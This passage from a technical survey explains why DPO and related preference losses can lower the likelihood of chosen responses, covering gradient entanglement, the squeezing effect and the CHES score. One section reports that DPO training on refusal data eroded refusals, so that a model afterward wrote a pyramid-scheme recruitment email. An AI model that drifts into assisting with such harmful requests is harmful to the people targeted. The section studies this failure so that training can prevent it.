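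| ‖a‖² | ‖b‖² | a·b | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 4 | 9 | 3 | +1 | −6 | +7 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 | +3 |

Both likelihoods fall only if the gradients are similar and the rejected response has the longer one. The cosine similarity, which is the inner product divided by both lengths, is 5/(2 × 3) = 0.83 in the first row. The chosen response's likelihood falls when this cosine exceeds ‖a‖/‖b‖, which is 0.67 here. If the gradients have equal length, the chosen response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, however similar the gradients are, unless they are identical.

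Yuan and colleagues observed that the rejected response often has the longer gradient. The softmax may partly explain this. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the logits has the entry 1 − p for the token itself and −p_j for every other token, so unlikely tokens have longer gradients. With a two-token vocabulary, the squared length is 0.02 for a token with probability 0.9 and 1.62 for one with probability 0.1. Lowering a rejected response's probability therefore tends to lengthen its gradient, which raises the chance that both likelihoods fall at later steps.

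### Why shared tokens make the inner product large

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so its gradient is the sum of the token gradients. The inner product a·b is therefore the sum of the inner products between each token gradient in the chosen response and each token gradient in the rejected one. Some of these terms can be negative even when the total is large and positive.

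Responses of a single token do not show the problem. Yuan and colleagues analyse a model in which only the last layer is trainable and M tokens are equally likely. If h is the vector from which the last layer computes the logits, then

a·b = −‖h‖²/M and ‖a‖² = ‖b‖² = (1 − 1/M)‖h‖²

The inner product is negative because raising one token's probability lowers the other's. The chosen token's log-probability rises by C‖h‖² and the rejected token's falls by the same amount, whatever M is.

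The result changes when both responses continue with the same words after the point where they differ. Take "Positive sentiment" and "Negative sentiment". Training raises the probability of "sentiment" after "Positive" and lowers it after "Negative". These updates are nearly opposite, so the larger gradient determines whether the word becomes more or less likely. Yuan and colleagues, following Pal and colleagues, assume that the model is more certain of the shared word in the chosen response than in the rejected one. The rejected response then has the larger gradient at this position, and the shared word becomes less likely.

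Suppose, for example, that there are only two possible words, both contexts use the same trainable logits, and the shared word has probability 0.9 in the chosen response and 0.7 in the rejected one. The token gradients are (0.1, −0.1) and (0.3, −0.3), with squared lengths 0.02 and 0.18 and an inner product of 0.06. The shared word's log-probability falls by 0.04 in the chosen response and 0.12 in the rejected one, in units of C. At the word where the responses differ, the chosen log-probability rises by 1 − p_w + p_l, where p_w and p_l are the probabilities of the chosen and rejected words. If these are equal, the rise is 1. Twenty-five such shared words cancel this rise, and more than twenty-five make the chosen response less likely overall.

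In this simplified model, the likelihood of the shared opening words does not change, because their two gradients are identical and cancel in a − b. A real network uses the same weights at every position, so an update computed from later words can still change the likelihood of the opening ones, which moves both responses by the same amount. Yuan and colleagues' proof indicates that the two responses are more likely to move together when their shared opening is longer.

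A test of the theory used GPT-2 small, fine-tuned to label the sentiment of tweets. The chosen response gave the correct label and the rejected response gave the opposite one, in several formats. When the response was the label alone, DPO raised the chosen log-probability, and the cosine between the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities became negative and stayed there. When the word "sentiment" followed the label, the chosen log-probability fell. When the response continued with "sentiment based on my judgement", it fell further and the cosine was higher. In a format with shared words on both sides of the label, the gradients of "positive" and "negative" had a negative inner product, while those of some identical words had cosines close to 1. The conflict between raising the chosen response's likelihood and lowering the rejected one's was therefore concentrated in the shared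 words, which carry no information about the preference.

In both formats with shared words, the likelihood of the chosen response fell, even though the measured gradients still satisfied the theory's condition for it to rise. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the first-order approximation is too loose. The other training pairs may also have contributed, since every example in a format uses the same two sentences and the tweet determines which one is chosen.

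### Opposite trends from the same loss

For a more realistic test, Yuan and colleagues used TL;DR, a dataset of human comparisons between summaries. They trained the chat versions of Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B with DPO (β = 0.1) for one epoch, using the same learning rate and batch size and no supervised stage beforehand. On held-out pairs, the gap between the chosen and rejected log-probabilities widened for both models. Both log-probabilities trended up for Mistral 7B, especially near the end of training, and down for Llama-3 8B. The chosen and rejected log-probabilities rose and fell together from step to step.

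The runs used the same loss, data and main settings, so the opposite trends must come from differences between the models. Elsewhere in the paper, Yuan and colleagues say that DPO tends to lower both likelihoods, which suggests that the Mistral run is an exception.

On this dataset, the cosine between the chosen and rejected gradients was roughly 0.8 to 0.9 for both models and all nine losses tested. At a cosine of 0.85, a DPO step moves the likelihoods of the two responses in opposite directions only if the ratio of the gradient lengths is between 0.85 and 1.18. If one gradient is 20% longer than the other, both likelihoods move in the same direction.

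Averages also hide large differences between pairs. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) plots the change in likelihood for every chosen response in a training set. After one epoch of DPO, a significant portion of the chosen responses were much less likely than under the reference model, and the distribution shifted further down as training continued.

### Two directions and two weights

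DPO gives the gradients a and b equal weight. Other losses do not, and Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement*, use this to compare them. Any loss that depends on the parameters only through the two log-probabilities has a gradient-descent step of the form

Δθ = η(d_w a − d_l b)

where d_w is the rate at which the loss falls as the chosen log-probability rises, and d_l is the rate at which it falls as the rejected log-probability drops. The model and the data determine a and b. The formula for the loss affects only the two weights.

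The table gives the weights for five losses, where n_w and n_l are the numbers of tokens in the chosen and rejected responses, z is each loss's scaled gap, and h is the change in the gap from its reference value. For SLiC-HF, the supervised term uses the chosen response as its target text.

| Loss | Chosen weight d_w | Rejected weight d_l | Ratio d_w/d_l |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | βσ(−z) | βσ(−z) | 1 |
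| IPO, original version | 2(1/(2β) − h) | 2(1/(2β) − h) | 1 |
| SLiC-HF, gap below δ | 1 + λ | 1 | 1 + λ |
| CPO | βσ(−z) + 1 | βσ(−z) | 1 + 1/(βσ(−z)) |
| SimPO | (β/n_w)σ(γ − z) | (β/n_l)σ(γ − z) | n_l/n_w |

The same Taylor expansion as before gives the changes for arbitrary weights:

change in chosen log-probability ≈ η(d_w‖a‖² − d_l a·b)

change in rejected log-probability ≈ η(d_w a·b − d_l‖b‖²)

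Suppose both weights and the inner product are positive, and write r for the ratio d_w/d_l. The chosen response does not fall if r is at least a·b/‖a‖². The rejected response does not rise if r is at most ‖b‖²/a·b. Together these conditions give

a·b/‖a‖² ≤ r ≤ ‖b‖²/a·b

Chen and colleagues call this range the disentanglement band. With squared lengths of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5, it runs from 5/4 = 1.25 to 9/5 = 1.8. DPO's ratio of 1 is below the band. The next table shows the changes at other ratios, in units of ηd_l.

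| Ratio r | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 1.25 | 0 | −2.75 | +2.75 |
| 1.5 | +1 | −1.5 | +2.5 |
| 1.8 | +2.2 | 0 | +2.2 |
| 2 | +3 | +1 | +2 |
| 5 | +15 | +16 | −1 |

The last row shows that DPO's guarantee of a wider gap does not hold when the weights are unequal. In this example, training raises the rejected response faster than the chosen one when the ratio is above 4. CPO can reach such ratios because its supervised term adds a constant to the chosen weight, while β shrinks the contribution of the preference term. With β = 0.1 and a gap of zero, its ratio is 21. The total loss still falls because the supervised term decreases.

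The upper limit of the band is 1/ρ² times the lower one, where ρ is the cosine similarity, so the band's relative width depends only on ρ. That factor is 1.56 when ρ is 0.8 and 1.23 when ρ is 0.9, and the band closes as ρ approaches 1. Its midpoint on a logarithmic scale is ‖b‖/‖a‖, or 1.5 in the example. When the inner product is zero or negative, every positive ratio separates the responses.

IPO weights the gradients of the two responses in the same ratio as DPO, but its step can reverse direction. Once a pair's gap exceeds the target, both weights become negative and the step narrows the gap. With the example's gradients, both responses' likelihoods fall while the gap is below the target and rise when it is above.

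Several of Yuan and colleagues' TL;DR results for Mistral 7B are consistent with these ratios. SLiC-HF, CPO and RRHF, whose supervised terms increase the chosen weight, all raised the chosen log-probability. SPPO, which has a separate squared target for each response and also gives the chosen gradient the larger weight, raised the chosen log-probability and lowered the rejected one.

Chen and colleagues trained models from 410 million to 7 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and recorded the ratio, the limits of the band and both log-probabilities during training. On the smallest model, Pythia-410M, the ratio for DPO and IPO repeatedly fell below the band, and both responses became less likely. CPO's ratio was often near or above the upper limit, and both responses became more likely. The pattern was stronger on Pythia-2.8B and milder on Qwen2.5-7B.

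A loss with separate terms for the two responses does not guarantee a ratio inside the band. DDRO, one such loss, left the band on Pythia-2.8B. DIL-BCE, another, did better, and its weights may explain why. They are σ(−s_w) and σ(s_l), where s_w and s_l are the changes in the chosen and rejected log-probabilities since the reference model. At the start both weights are 1/2, so the ratio is 1, as in DPO. If both log-probabilities then fall by 0.22, the ratio rises to exp(0.22), or about 1.25, the lower limit of the band in the example. A joint rise lowers the ratio, whereas DPO's ratio stays at 1 throughout. This fits Chen and colleagues' observation that training may enter the desired regime only after an initial period.

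Chen and colleagues reduced the computation needed for the measurements by estimating gradient lengths and cosines from only the parameters near the output. On Mistral-7B, these estimates gave nearly the same band as the full set of trainable parameters. The match between the band and the curves supports using the first-order formula to predict the direction of movement. It doesn't show that a model inside the band gives better answers. Chen and colleagues tested that separately with a method that adjusts the ratio during training.

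### Length normalization and the target margin

With length normalization, SimPO's weight ratio is the length of the rejected response divided by the length of the chosen one. If the example's chosen response has 100 tokens and its rejected response has 150, the ratio is 1.5, in the middle of the band. The chosen response then rises by 1 and the rejected one falls by 1.5. If the lengths are swapped and the gradients stay the same, the ratio is 0.67. The chosen response then falls by 2.3 and the rejected one by 5.7, which is worse for the chosen response than under DPO.

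Normalization therefore helps when the longer response also has the larger gradient norm. Longer responses plausibly do, since a response's gradient is a sum over its tokens. If the norm grew in proportion to the number of tokens, SimPO's ratio would equal ‖b‖/‖a‖, the midpoint of the band. Yuan and colleagues accordingly expect SimPO to separate the responses more easily than DPO when their lengths differ greatly. When the responses are equally long, the two losses have the same ratio. In the TL;DR runs, the average log-probability per token fell for both responses under SimPO.

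SimPO's target margin γ and β both cancel out of the ratio, so the margin affects only the size of the step. At a scaled gap of 2, the factor σ(γ − z) is 0.12 without a margin and 0.27 with γ = 1. The margin therefore keeps a pair's updates large for longer, though it does not cause entanglement. If those updates lower the likelihood of the chosen response, the margin prolongs the decline.

### What the analysis of a single pair leaves out

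The formulas so far describe one small step of plain gradient descent on one pair. Chen and colleagues call their conditions local in time and say they don't use them to predict exact trajectories. Their experiments use AdamW, which rescales each parameter's gradient and carries over part of earlier updates, so the actual step is not exactly a weighted difference of a and b.

The formulas also omit every response outside the pair. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) derives the same inner-product conditions for probabilities instead of log-probabilities and extends the analysis to a third response. Under DPO, the log-probability of a third response with gradient c changes by about C(c·a − c·b), so it rises if c has a larger inner product with the chosen response's gradient a than with the rejected response's gradient b. When both responses in the pair lose probability, the softmax also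 affects which other responses gain it, through the squeezing effect.

Other training pairs matter for the same reason. If a batch contains many pairs, with gradients a_i and b_i and step factors C_i, the chosen response of pair k changes by approximately

Σ_i C_i a_k·(a_i − b_i)

Yuan and colleagues' formula covers only the i = k term, the pair's effect on its own chosen response. If that term is +1 and 31 other pairs contribute −0.1 each, the chosen response's log-likelihood falls by 2.1, even though its own pair alone would have raised it. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* gives the corresponding sum for the gap. In that sum, only the pair's own term is guaranteed to be non-negative, so a batch step can even narrow an individual pair's gap.

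In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) compared one gradient step on a single pair with one step on a whole dataset. They used 64 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response written by ChatGPT-4o. For each prompt, they added an unrelated third response and a reworded version of the chosen one. After the step on a single pair, the chosen response typically became more likely and the rejected one less likely. The reworded version also became more likely, and the likelihood of the unrelated response hardly changed. After the step on the whole dataset, many of the chosen responses became less likely.

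Kim and colleagues attribute this to "semantic spillover", in which the update for one response also changes similar responses in other pairs. Within each of these pairs, entanglement was too weak to lower the chosen response's likelihood, so the falls must have come from the combined step. However, the experiment does not fully isolate interference because the batch update, as they write it, sums the gradients instead of averaging them, which also makes the step larger and the first-order approximation less accurate.

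Kim and colleagues' theorem cannot explain why both likelihoods fall. It predicts that a response becomes more likely whenever its share of wins in the data exceeds its implied probability of winning. A chosen response that appears in only one pair has won every comparison, so its likelihood should always rise. Kim and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to correlations between different responses, which the theorem leaves out because it has no inner products between them.

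*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the sum over pairs from a single step to a whole training run. It assumes that the gradients stay close to their initial values (the neural tangent kernel regime). The total parameter change is then a weighted sum of the initial differences a_i − b_i, where each weight is the pair's step factor accumulated over training. Since the step factor shrinks as a pair's gap grows, pairs that the model separates slowly accumulate the most weight. The final likelihood of a chosen response can therefore depend heavily on other pairs that are hard to separate.

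Interference also limits what the disentanglement band can guarantee. Chen and colleagues compute the band from the two gradients of a single pair, so the rest of the batch can lower the likelihood of a pair's chosen response even when that pair is inside its band. In one Mistral-7B run with CPO, they adjusted the weights to keep the ratio near the middle of the band, but both log-probabilities still fell together for short periods.

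## Where the lost probability goes

When the chosen and rejected responses both become less likely, the lost probability goes to other responses. Ren and Sutherland (2025) argue in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that it moves to whatever the model was already most likely to write. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unintentional Unalignment* that where it goes depends on how the model represents the two responses internally, and they show that it can go to a response that means the opposite of the chosen one.

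### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland begin with a single softmax over a handful of outputs. To make an output y less likely, training performs gradient ascent on its loss, −log p_y, which is an ordinary training step with the sign reversed. Suppose that only the last layer of the network is trainable. A step of size s then changes the logits as follows:

z_i rises by s × p_i, for every output i other than y

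z_y falls by s × (1 − p_y)

Here s is the learning rate multiplied by the squared length of the last layer's input vector. Each unpenalized logit rises in proportion to its output's current probability, so the most likely of these outputs gets the largest logit increase.

Take four outputs with probabilities 0.80, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01, and apply one step of size 1 against the last.

| Output | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
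|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | +0.80 | 0.890 |
| B | 0.15 | +0.15 | 0.087 |
| C | 0.04 | +0.04 | 0.021 |
| D (penalized) | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 |

D loses only 0.008 of probability, but A gains 0.090. Most of that gain comes from B and C, which the step did not penalize. The entropy of the distribution falls from 0.64 to 0.41 nats.

B becomes less likely even though its logit rises. The softmax in effect multiplies each probability by the exponential of its logit change, then divides by a common factor so that the probabilities sum to one. Here that factor is 2.00, which is larger than B's multiplier, exp(0.15) = 1.16, but smaller than A's, exp(0.80) = 2.23.

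For a small step, a first-order expansion gives a simple condition. An unpenalized output i becomes more likely when

p_i + p_y > Σ_j p_j²

The right-hand side measures how concentrated the distribution is. It equals 1 when one output has all the probability and 1/n when n outputs share it equally. In the example it is 0.66, so A gains because 0.80 + 0.01 is greater than 0.66, while B and C lose. The condition accounts for two trends that Ren and Sutherland describe. Fewer outputs gain when the distribution is more peaked, which raises the right-hand side, or when the penalized output is less likely, which lowers the left-hand side. They also prove that, for any step size, the penalized output loses probability and the most likely of the other outputs gains it. They call this the squeezing effect.

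If the step penalizes A instead, the probabilities become 0.74, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.01. B, C and D all gain, and entropy rises from 0.64 to 0.74. Penalizing a likely output can therefore spread probability out, instead of concentrating it as penalizing an unlikely one does.

Ren and Sutherland found the same pattern in a simulation with 50 outputs. When all outputs were about equally likely, penalizing one spread its lost probability evenly over the others. When they penalized the top output of a peaked distribution, a few other likely outputs gained probability. When they penalized an output with a probability of about 10^−5, the most likely output gained probability and even fairly likely ones lost it. The effect was more obvious with 1,000 outputs, and language models often have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens.

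Off-policy preference data tend to create this last situation, because the rejected response may contain many tokens that the model being trained would hardly ever produce. DPO does not compensate for this at the start of training, when its step factor is the same for every pair, no matter how unlikely the rejected response is.

### Tracking probability in language models

Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained the models on 5,000 preference pairs from either UltraFeedback or Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human comparisons between assistant responses. For 500 of the training prompts, they separately tracked the average log-likelihood of the chosen responses, the rejected responses, ChatGPT's rewordings of each, chosen responses to other prompts, unrelated English sentences and random strings of words.

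During supervised fine-tuning, the chosen responses became steadily more likely. During DPO, all the tracked responses eventually became less likely, including those that appeared in no preference pair. The chosen responses lost probability more slowly than their rewordings did, and the rejected responses lost it faster than theirs. The upward push on chosen responses and the downward push on rejected ones therefore still spread to similar text, but they could not explain why every tracked response became less likely.

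Ren and Sutherland then gave the model the prompt and the chosen response up to each position, and recorded the log-probability of the most likely next token. The sum over all positions rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs of DPO. For a response of 100 tokens, that would raise the typical probability of the top token from 0.32 to 0.53. The log-probability of the chosen response had risen less during supervised fine-tuning, from −130 to −90.

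This supports the squeezing effect for single tokens. It doesn't identify a whole response that gained the probability, because the top tokens at successive positions may not form a sentence. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the more peaked distributions may also explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after DPO.

Ren and Sutherland also compared DPO after zero, one and ten epochs of supervised fine-tuning, and the probabilities of the tracked responses fell faster after more epochs. They argue that longer fine-tuning on chosen responses makes the distribution more peaked and the rejected responses less likely, and that both changes strengthen squeezing. Some of the harm that people attribute to the preference loss may therefore depend on the supervised stage before it.

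### Training on rejected responses first

If squeezing is worst when the rejected response is unlikely, making that response more likely before DPO should reduce squeezing. Ren and Sutherland tested this by running supervised fine-tuning on both the chosen and rejected responses before ordinary DPO, and compared the result with the usual procedure, which fine-tunes only on chosen responses. Both versions used Qwen1.5-1.8B, Anthropic-HH and two epochs of supervised fine-tuning.

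The extra responses changed likelihoods as predicted. The likelihoods of the tracked responses fell more slowly during DPO, and the log-probability of the model's top tokens dropped at the start of DPO and ended lower than under the usual procedure. Two language models compared the two procedures' responses to about 1,000 test prompts. The table gives the share of comparisons that the modified procedure won.

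| Epochs of DPO | Judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo | Judged by Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Before DPO, the model trained on rejected responses was slightly worse, as expected. After DPO it was better, although Claude's preference for it was weak at two and six epochs. The modified supervised stage also trained on twice as many responses, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of squeezing. The comparison also excluded degenerate responses, which Ren and Sutherland found less often with the modified procedure, so the win rates may understate the procedure's advantage.

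### Benign and catastrophic displacement

Razin and colleagues, who introduced the term "likelihood displacement", measure it by the average log-likelihood of the chosen responses in the training set. They call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen response, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Earlier explanations for the lost probability included long responses, large datasets, limited model capacity and the supervised stage. To rule these out, Razin and colleagues trained models on one prompt at a time, with one-token responses. In each prompt, they asked whether the model would say a given statement. After a short supervised stage, they ran 100 steps of DPO with β = 0.1. They also repeated the experiment with up to ten prompts. The table shows the largest average fall in the chosen token's probability at any time during training.

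| Model | Preference | Chosen token's probability | Gaining tokens with a similar meaning | Gaining tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | forms of "yes" | none |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | forms of "no" | forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | forms of "yes" | none |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | forms of "no" | "yes", "Yeah" |
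| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | forms of "yes" | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | forms of "sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The largest fall in probability, for Llama-3-8B's "Yes", was benign. By the end of training, lower-case "yes" had gained 0.26 and the same word with a space in front had gained 0.69. These are separate tokens, but they give the same answer.

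The meaning reversed only when the chosen and rejected tokens meant nearly the same thing. In OLMo-1B's runs on "No" over "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen by an average of 0.40 after five steps. The reversal was brief, and after 25 steps "no" with a leading space had gained 0.90. For Llama-3-8B, "Sure" also recovered and was much more likely at the end of training than at the start. The experiment shows that a preference between two similar tokens can raise the probability of an opposite one, but not that the opposite one stays likely.

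Displacement also occurred with IPO and with base models that had no supervised stage. Displacement therefore doesn't require a supervised stage, although Ren and Sutherland found that one can make it worse.

### Why "Yes" can gain from "No" over "Never"

The last layer of a language model stores one vector for each token, its unembedding W. The logit of a token z is the inner product W_z·h, where h is the hidden embedding, the vector that the rest of the network computes from the text so far. Razin and colleagues simplify the network by treating h as directly trainable. For one-token responses, a preference step then moves h in the direction W_w − W_l, the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. This changes the logit of every token z in proportion to

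W_z·(W_w − W_l)

Suppose unembeddings have two coordinates, one for negation and one for how plain the word is. Let "No" be (1, 1), "Never" (1.5, −1) and "Yes" (−1, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−0.5, 2). Most of the negation cancels, leaving a small component towards affirmation. The inner products with this difference are 1.5 for "No", −2.75 for "Never" and 2.5 for "Yes", so the logit of "Yes" rises the most.

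If the probabilities are 0.60 for "No", 0.35 for "Yes" and 0.05 for "Never", the average logit change is 1.64. The log-probability of "No" then changes at a rate of 1.5 − 1.64 = −0.14, and that of "Yes" at +0.86. Training also changes the unembeddings, which pushes the probability of "No" up. Whether that probability falls in a real model depends on which effect is larger.

The same cancellation can occur in real unembeddings, which have thousands of coordinates. For Gemma-2B, Razin and colleagues took the difference between the unembeddings of "No" and "Never" and separated it into a part along the unembedding of "No", with length 0.16, and a part perpendicular to it, with length 3.14. Nearly all of the movement in h was therefore in directions unrelated to "No", where tokens with quite different meanings can gain probability.

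### A similarity score for preference pairs

For longer responses, displacement also depends on the hidden embeddings at every position. Razin and colleagues summarize this dependence in the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden embeddings over all positions in the chosen response, and H_l the same sum for the rejected response. Then

CHES = H_w·H_l − ‖H_w‖²

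This has the same form as the condition for one DPO step to lower the chosen likelihood, with sums of hidden embeddings in place of gradients. If H_w = (3, 1), the score is 14 − 10 = 4 for H_l = (4, 2) and 5 − 10 = −5 for H_l = (1, 2). The higher score predicts more displacement. Computing the scores takes one forward pass over the data and no gradients.

The CHES score is an approximation. In the theorem behind it, each inner product between hidden embeddings has a coefficient that depends on the model's predictions, and CHES sets all of these coefficients to 1. Across the models and datasets that Razin and colleagues checked, on average over 69% of the coefficients were positive.

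They tested the score on OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. They selected five subsets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, ranging from the lowest CHES scores to the highest, and trained a separate model on each. For every model, the subsets' order by CHES score exactly matched their order by displacement. Chosen responses became much less likely after training on the highest-scoring pairs and more likely after training on the lowest-scoring ones. Two other measures of similarity, the edit distance between the responses and the inner product of their final hidden embeddings, did not predict displacement.

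CHES also depends on response length. Over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, so a longer rejected response usually raises a pair's score. Pairs with high scores often had a rejected response longer than the chosen one. To avoid selecting pairs by length, Razin and colleagues also define a normalized score, which replaces the sums H_w and H_l with averages over positions.

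### How training on refusals reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then looked for catastrophic displacement in a realistic safety task, training models to refuse unsafe requests. They used 435 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of such requests, and trained on 85% of them. The models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already refused most of the prompts.

For each prompt, Razin and colleagues sampled two responses from the model they were about to train. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. If both responses had the same label, a reward model chose between them. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals.

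After one epoch of DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on the test prompts fell by similar amounts. For example, when asked for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, Llama gave two refusals before training but wrote the email afterward. The training had no other goal, such as helpfulness, that could have competed with refusing.

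Razin and colleagues trained separate models on only the pairs where both responses were refusals and on only the pairs where neither was. Refusal rates fell in both cases, so the pairs of two refusals were not solely responsible for the drop.

They compared three remedies. The first added a supervised term on the chosen response to the DPO loss, using the weight that gave the highest refusal rate on the training set. The second kept only the 5% of pairs (about 18) with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores. These pairs tended to contrast a refusal with a non-refusal. The third used new pairs of one refusal and one non-refusal, written by various other models and labelled by people. The table gives the average change in the chosen responses' log-likelihood and the effect on refusals.

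| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | fell sharply |
| DPO with supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | did not fall |
| DPO, filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | rose more than with the supervised term |
| DPO, human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | did not fall |

Filtering raised refusal rates more than the supervised term did, even though the chosen responses still became much less likely. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as stricter filtering, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. The experiment covers one narrow task, and Razin and colleagues leave open whether filtering by CHES also helps with general instruction following.

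### When a falling chosen likelihood is harmless

In the filtered Llama run, the log-likelihood of the chosen refusals fell by 27.7 on average, making a typical one about a trillion times less likely. Yet the model refused more often. Any exact long response has a tiny probability even before training, and a refusal can be worded in many other ways. The overall refusal rate can therefore rise if those other wordings gain probability.

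Displacement is therefore more likely to be harmless when a prompt has many acceptable responses. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has improved general instruction following in many projects, which suggests that displacement there is often benign. In mathematics, few responses are correct, so almost any displacement from a correct solution is harmful. They interpret the drops in mathematics and reasoning scores that others have observed after DPO as examples of this harm.

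Developers cannot distinguish these cases by the log-likelihood of the chosen response, because ordinary DPO and DPO on filtered pairs both lowered it, with opposite effects on refusals. They have to sample from the trained model and check what it writes. Even a displacement that leaves quality intact may reduce output diversity if a few responses gain all the lost probability.

### Where the two explanations differ

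Both papers attribute the problem to pushing down the rejected response's probability, and conclude that responses outside the pair can gain probability that the chosen response loses. They disagree about whether squeezing is enough to explain displacement.

Ren and Sutherland's calculation includes only the downward push, but DPO also pushes the chosen response up. In the four-output example, let B be the chosen response and D the rejected one. If only the last layer is trainable, the terms that favoured A appear in both pushes with opposite signs and cancel. B's logit rises by 1, D's falls by 1 and the others stay the same. The probabilities of A, B, C and D become 0.64, 0.33, 0.03 and 0.003, so B's probability more than doubles and A's falls. Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen response can never become less likely in this setting. Displacement could occur in their one-token experiments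 because they trained the whole network.

Ren and Sutherland acknowledge the cancellation but argue that squeezing still dominates when the chosen and rejected tokens follow different text, as they do after two long responses diverge. They leave the interaction between the two pushes to future work. Both explanations could be right, since similarity between the responses may determine whether the chosen one loses probability, while squeezing helps determine which tokens gain it. The theory of Razin and colleagues does not predict in general which long responses gain probability.

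The explanations also lead to different advice about data. If unlikely rejected responses are the main problem, on-policy pairs should help, because the model was fairly likely to write both responses. But displacement still occurred in the refusal experiment, where the pairs were on-policy and training used each one only once. The chosen responses became more likely with the human-labelled pairs, which came from other models. Razin and colleagues used a lower learning rate for the human-labelled pairs, so the comparison isn't exact, but it is evidence that on-policy sampling does not prevent displacement when the two responses are too similar.

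### Later tests of squeezing

Later work has mostly tested squeezing by trying to reduce it. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, studied vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They attribute squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already finds very unlikely. Their loss multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a cooling weight:

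w = σ((average log-probability per token − floor) / τ)

The floor sets which responses count as easy, and τ sets how gradually the weight changes. With a floor of −3 and τ = 1, a rejected response with an average of −2 gets a weight of 0.73, and one with an average of −6 gets 0.05, so the objective barely pushes the second response down.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-72B with this loss after a modified supervised stage. The model scored 89.6 on MMBench, a test of image understanding, compared with 84.9 for DPO and 86.2 for supervised fine-tuning alone. Its CIDEr score, which measures agreement with human captions, was 142.6 on the COCO image dataset, compared with 136.9 for DPO.

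These gains are consistent with the squeezing effect but do not show that it caused them. Lowering the rejected response's weight to w also makes the chosen response's weight 1/w times as large as the rejected one's, and that alone can stop the chosen likelihood from falling.

The modified supervised stage is harder to interpret. It kept entropy higher than ordinary supervised fine-tuning did. Zhang and colleagues say it prevents rejected responses from becoming too unlikely, but the penalty in their formula applies when those responses are too likely, so it lowers their probability further. Ren and Sutherland's procedure instead raises the probability of rejected responses before DPO.

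*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (ICLR 2026) connects squeezing with curvature, the rate at which the slope of the loss changes. The paper tracks the residual, which is the difference between the model's probabilities and the target. Ordinary training shrinks the residual fastest in directions of high curvature. Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the update, so the residual grows fastest in those directions.

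Sharpness-aware minimization counteracts this growth. It computes each gradient at slightly shifted weights where the loss is higher, which steers training away from sharply curved regions. The paper's version shifts only the output layer's weights, so it adds little computation. It improved DPO on Pythia-2.8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B-IT. The paper treats squeezing and likelihood displacement as the same phenomenon, although Razin and colleagues had shown that one can occur without the other.

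*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) extends the analysis to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that samples several responses to each prompt and compares their rewards. Some tokens in failed responses are also useful in successful ones, and penalizing them limits how much the probability of the successful responses increases. A method that identifies these tokens improved the average scores of several Qwen2.5 models on mathematics benchmarks.

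## What contrastive representation learning shows about forced separation

Before DPO existed, researchers had studied the side effects of pushing examples apart in contrastive representation learning. A network called an encoder turns each image or text into an embedding, a vector scaled to length 1, so all embeddings lie on a sphere. The basic method, which needs no labels, makes two altered views of one item, for example by cropping and recolouring an image. It pulls their embeddings together while pushing the embeddings of other items away.

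### The InfoNCE loss

One view serves as the anchor and the other as the positive. The other items are the negatives. Let s_+ be the inner product of the anchor's embedding with the positive's, and s_k its inner product with that of negative k. All these similarities lie between −1 and 1. The usual loss, InfoNCE, is

loss = −log [exp(s_+/τ) / (exp(s_+/τ) + Σ_k exp(s_k/τ))]

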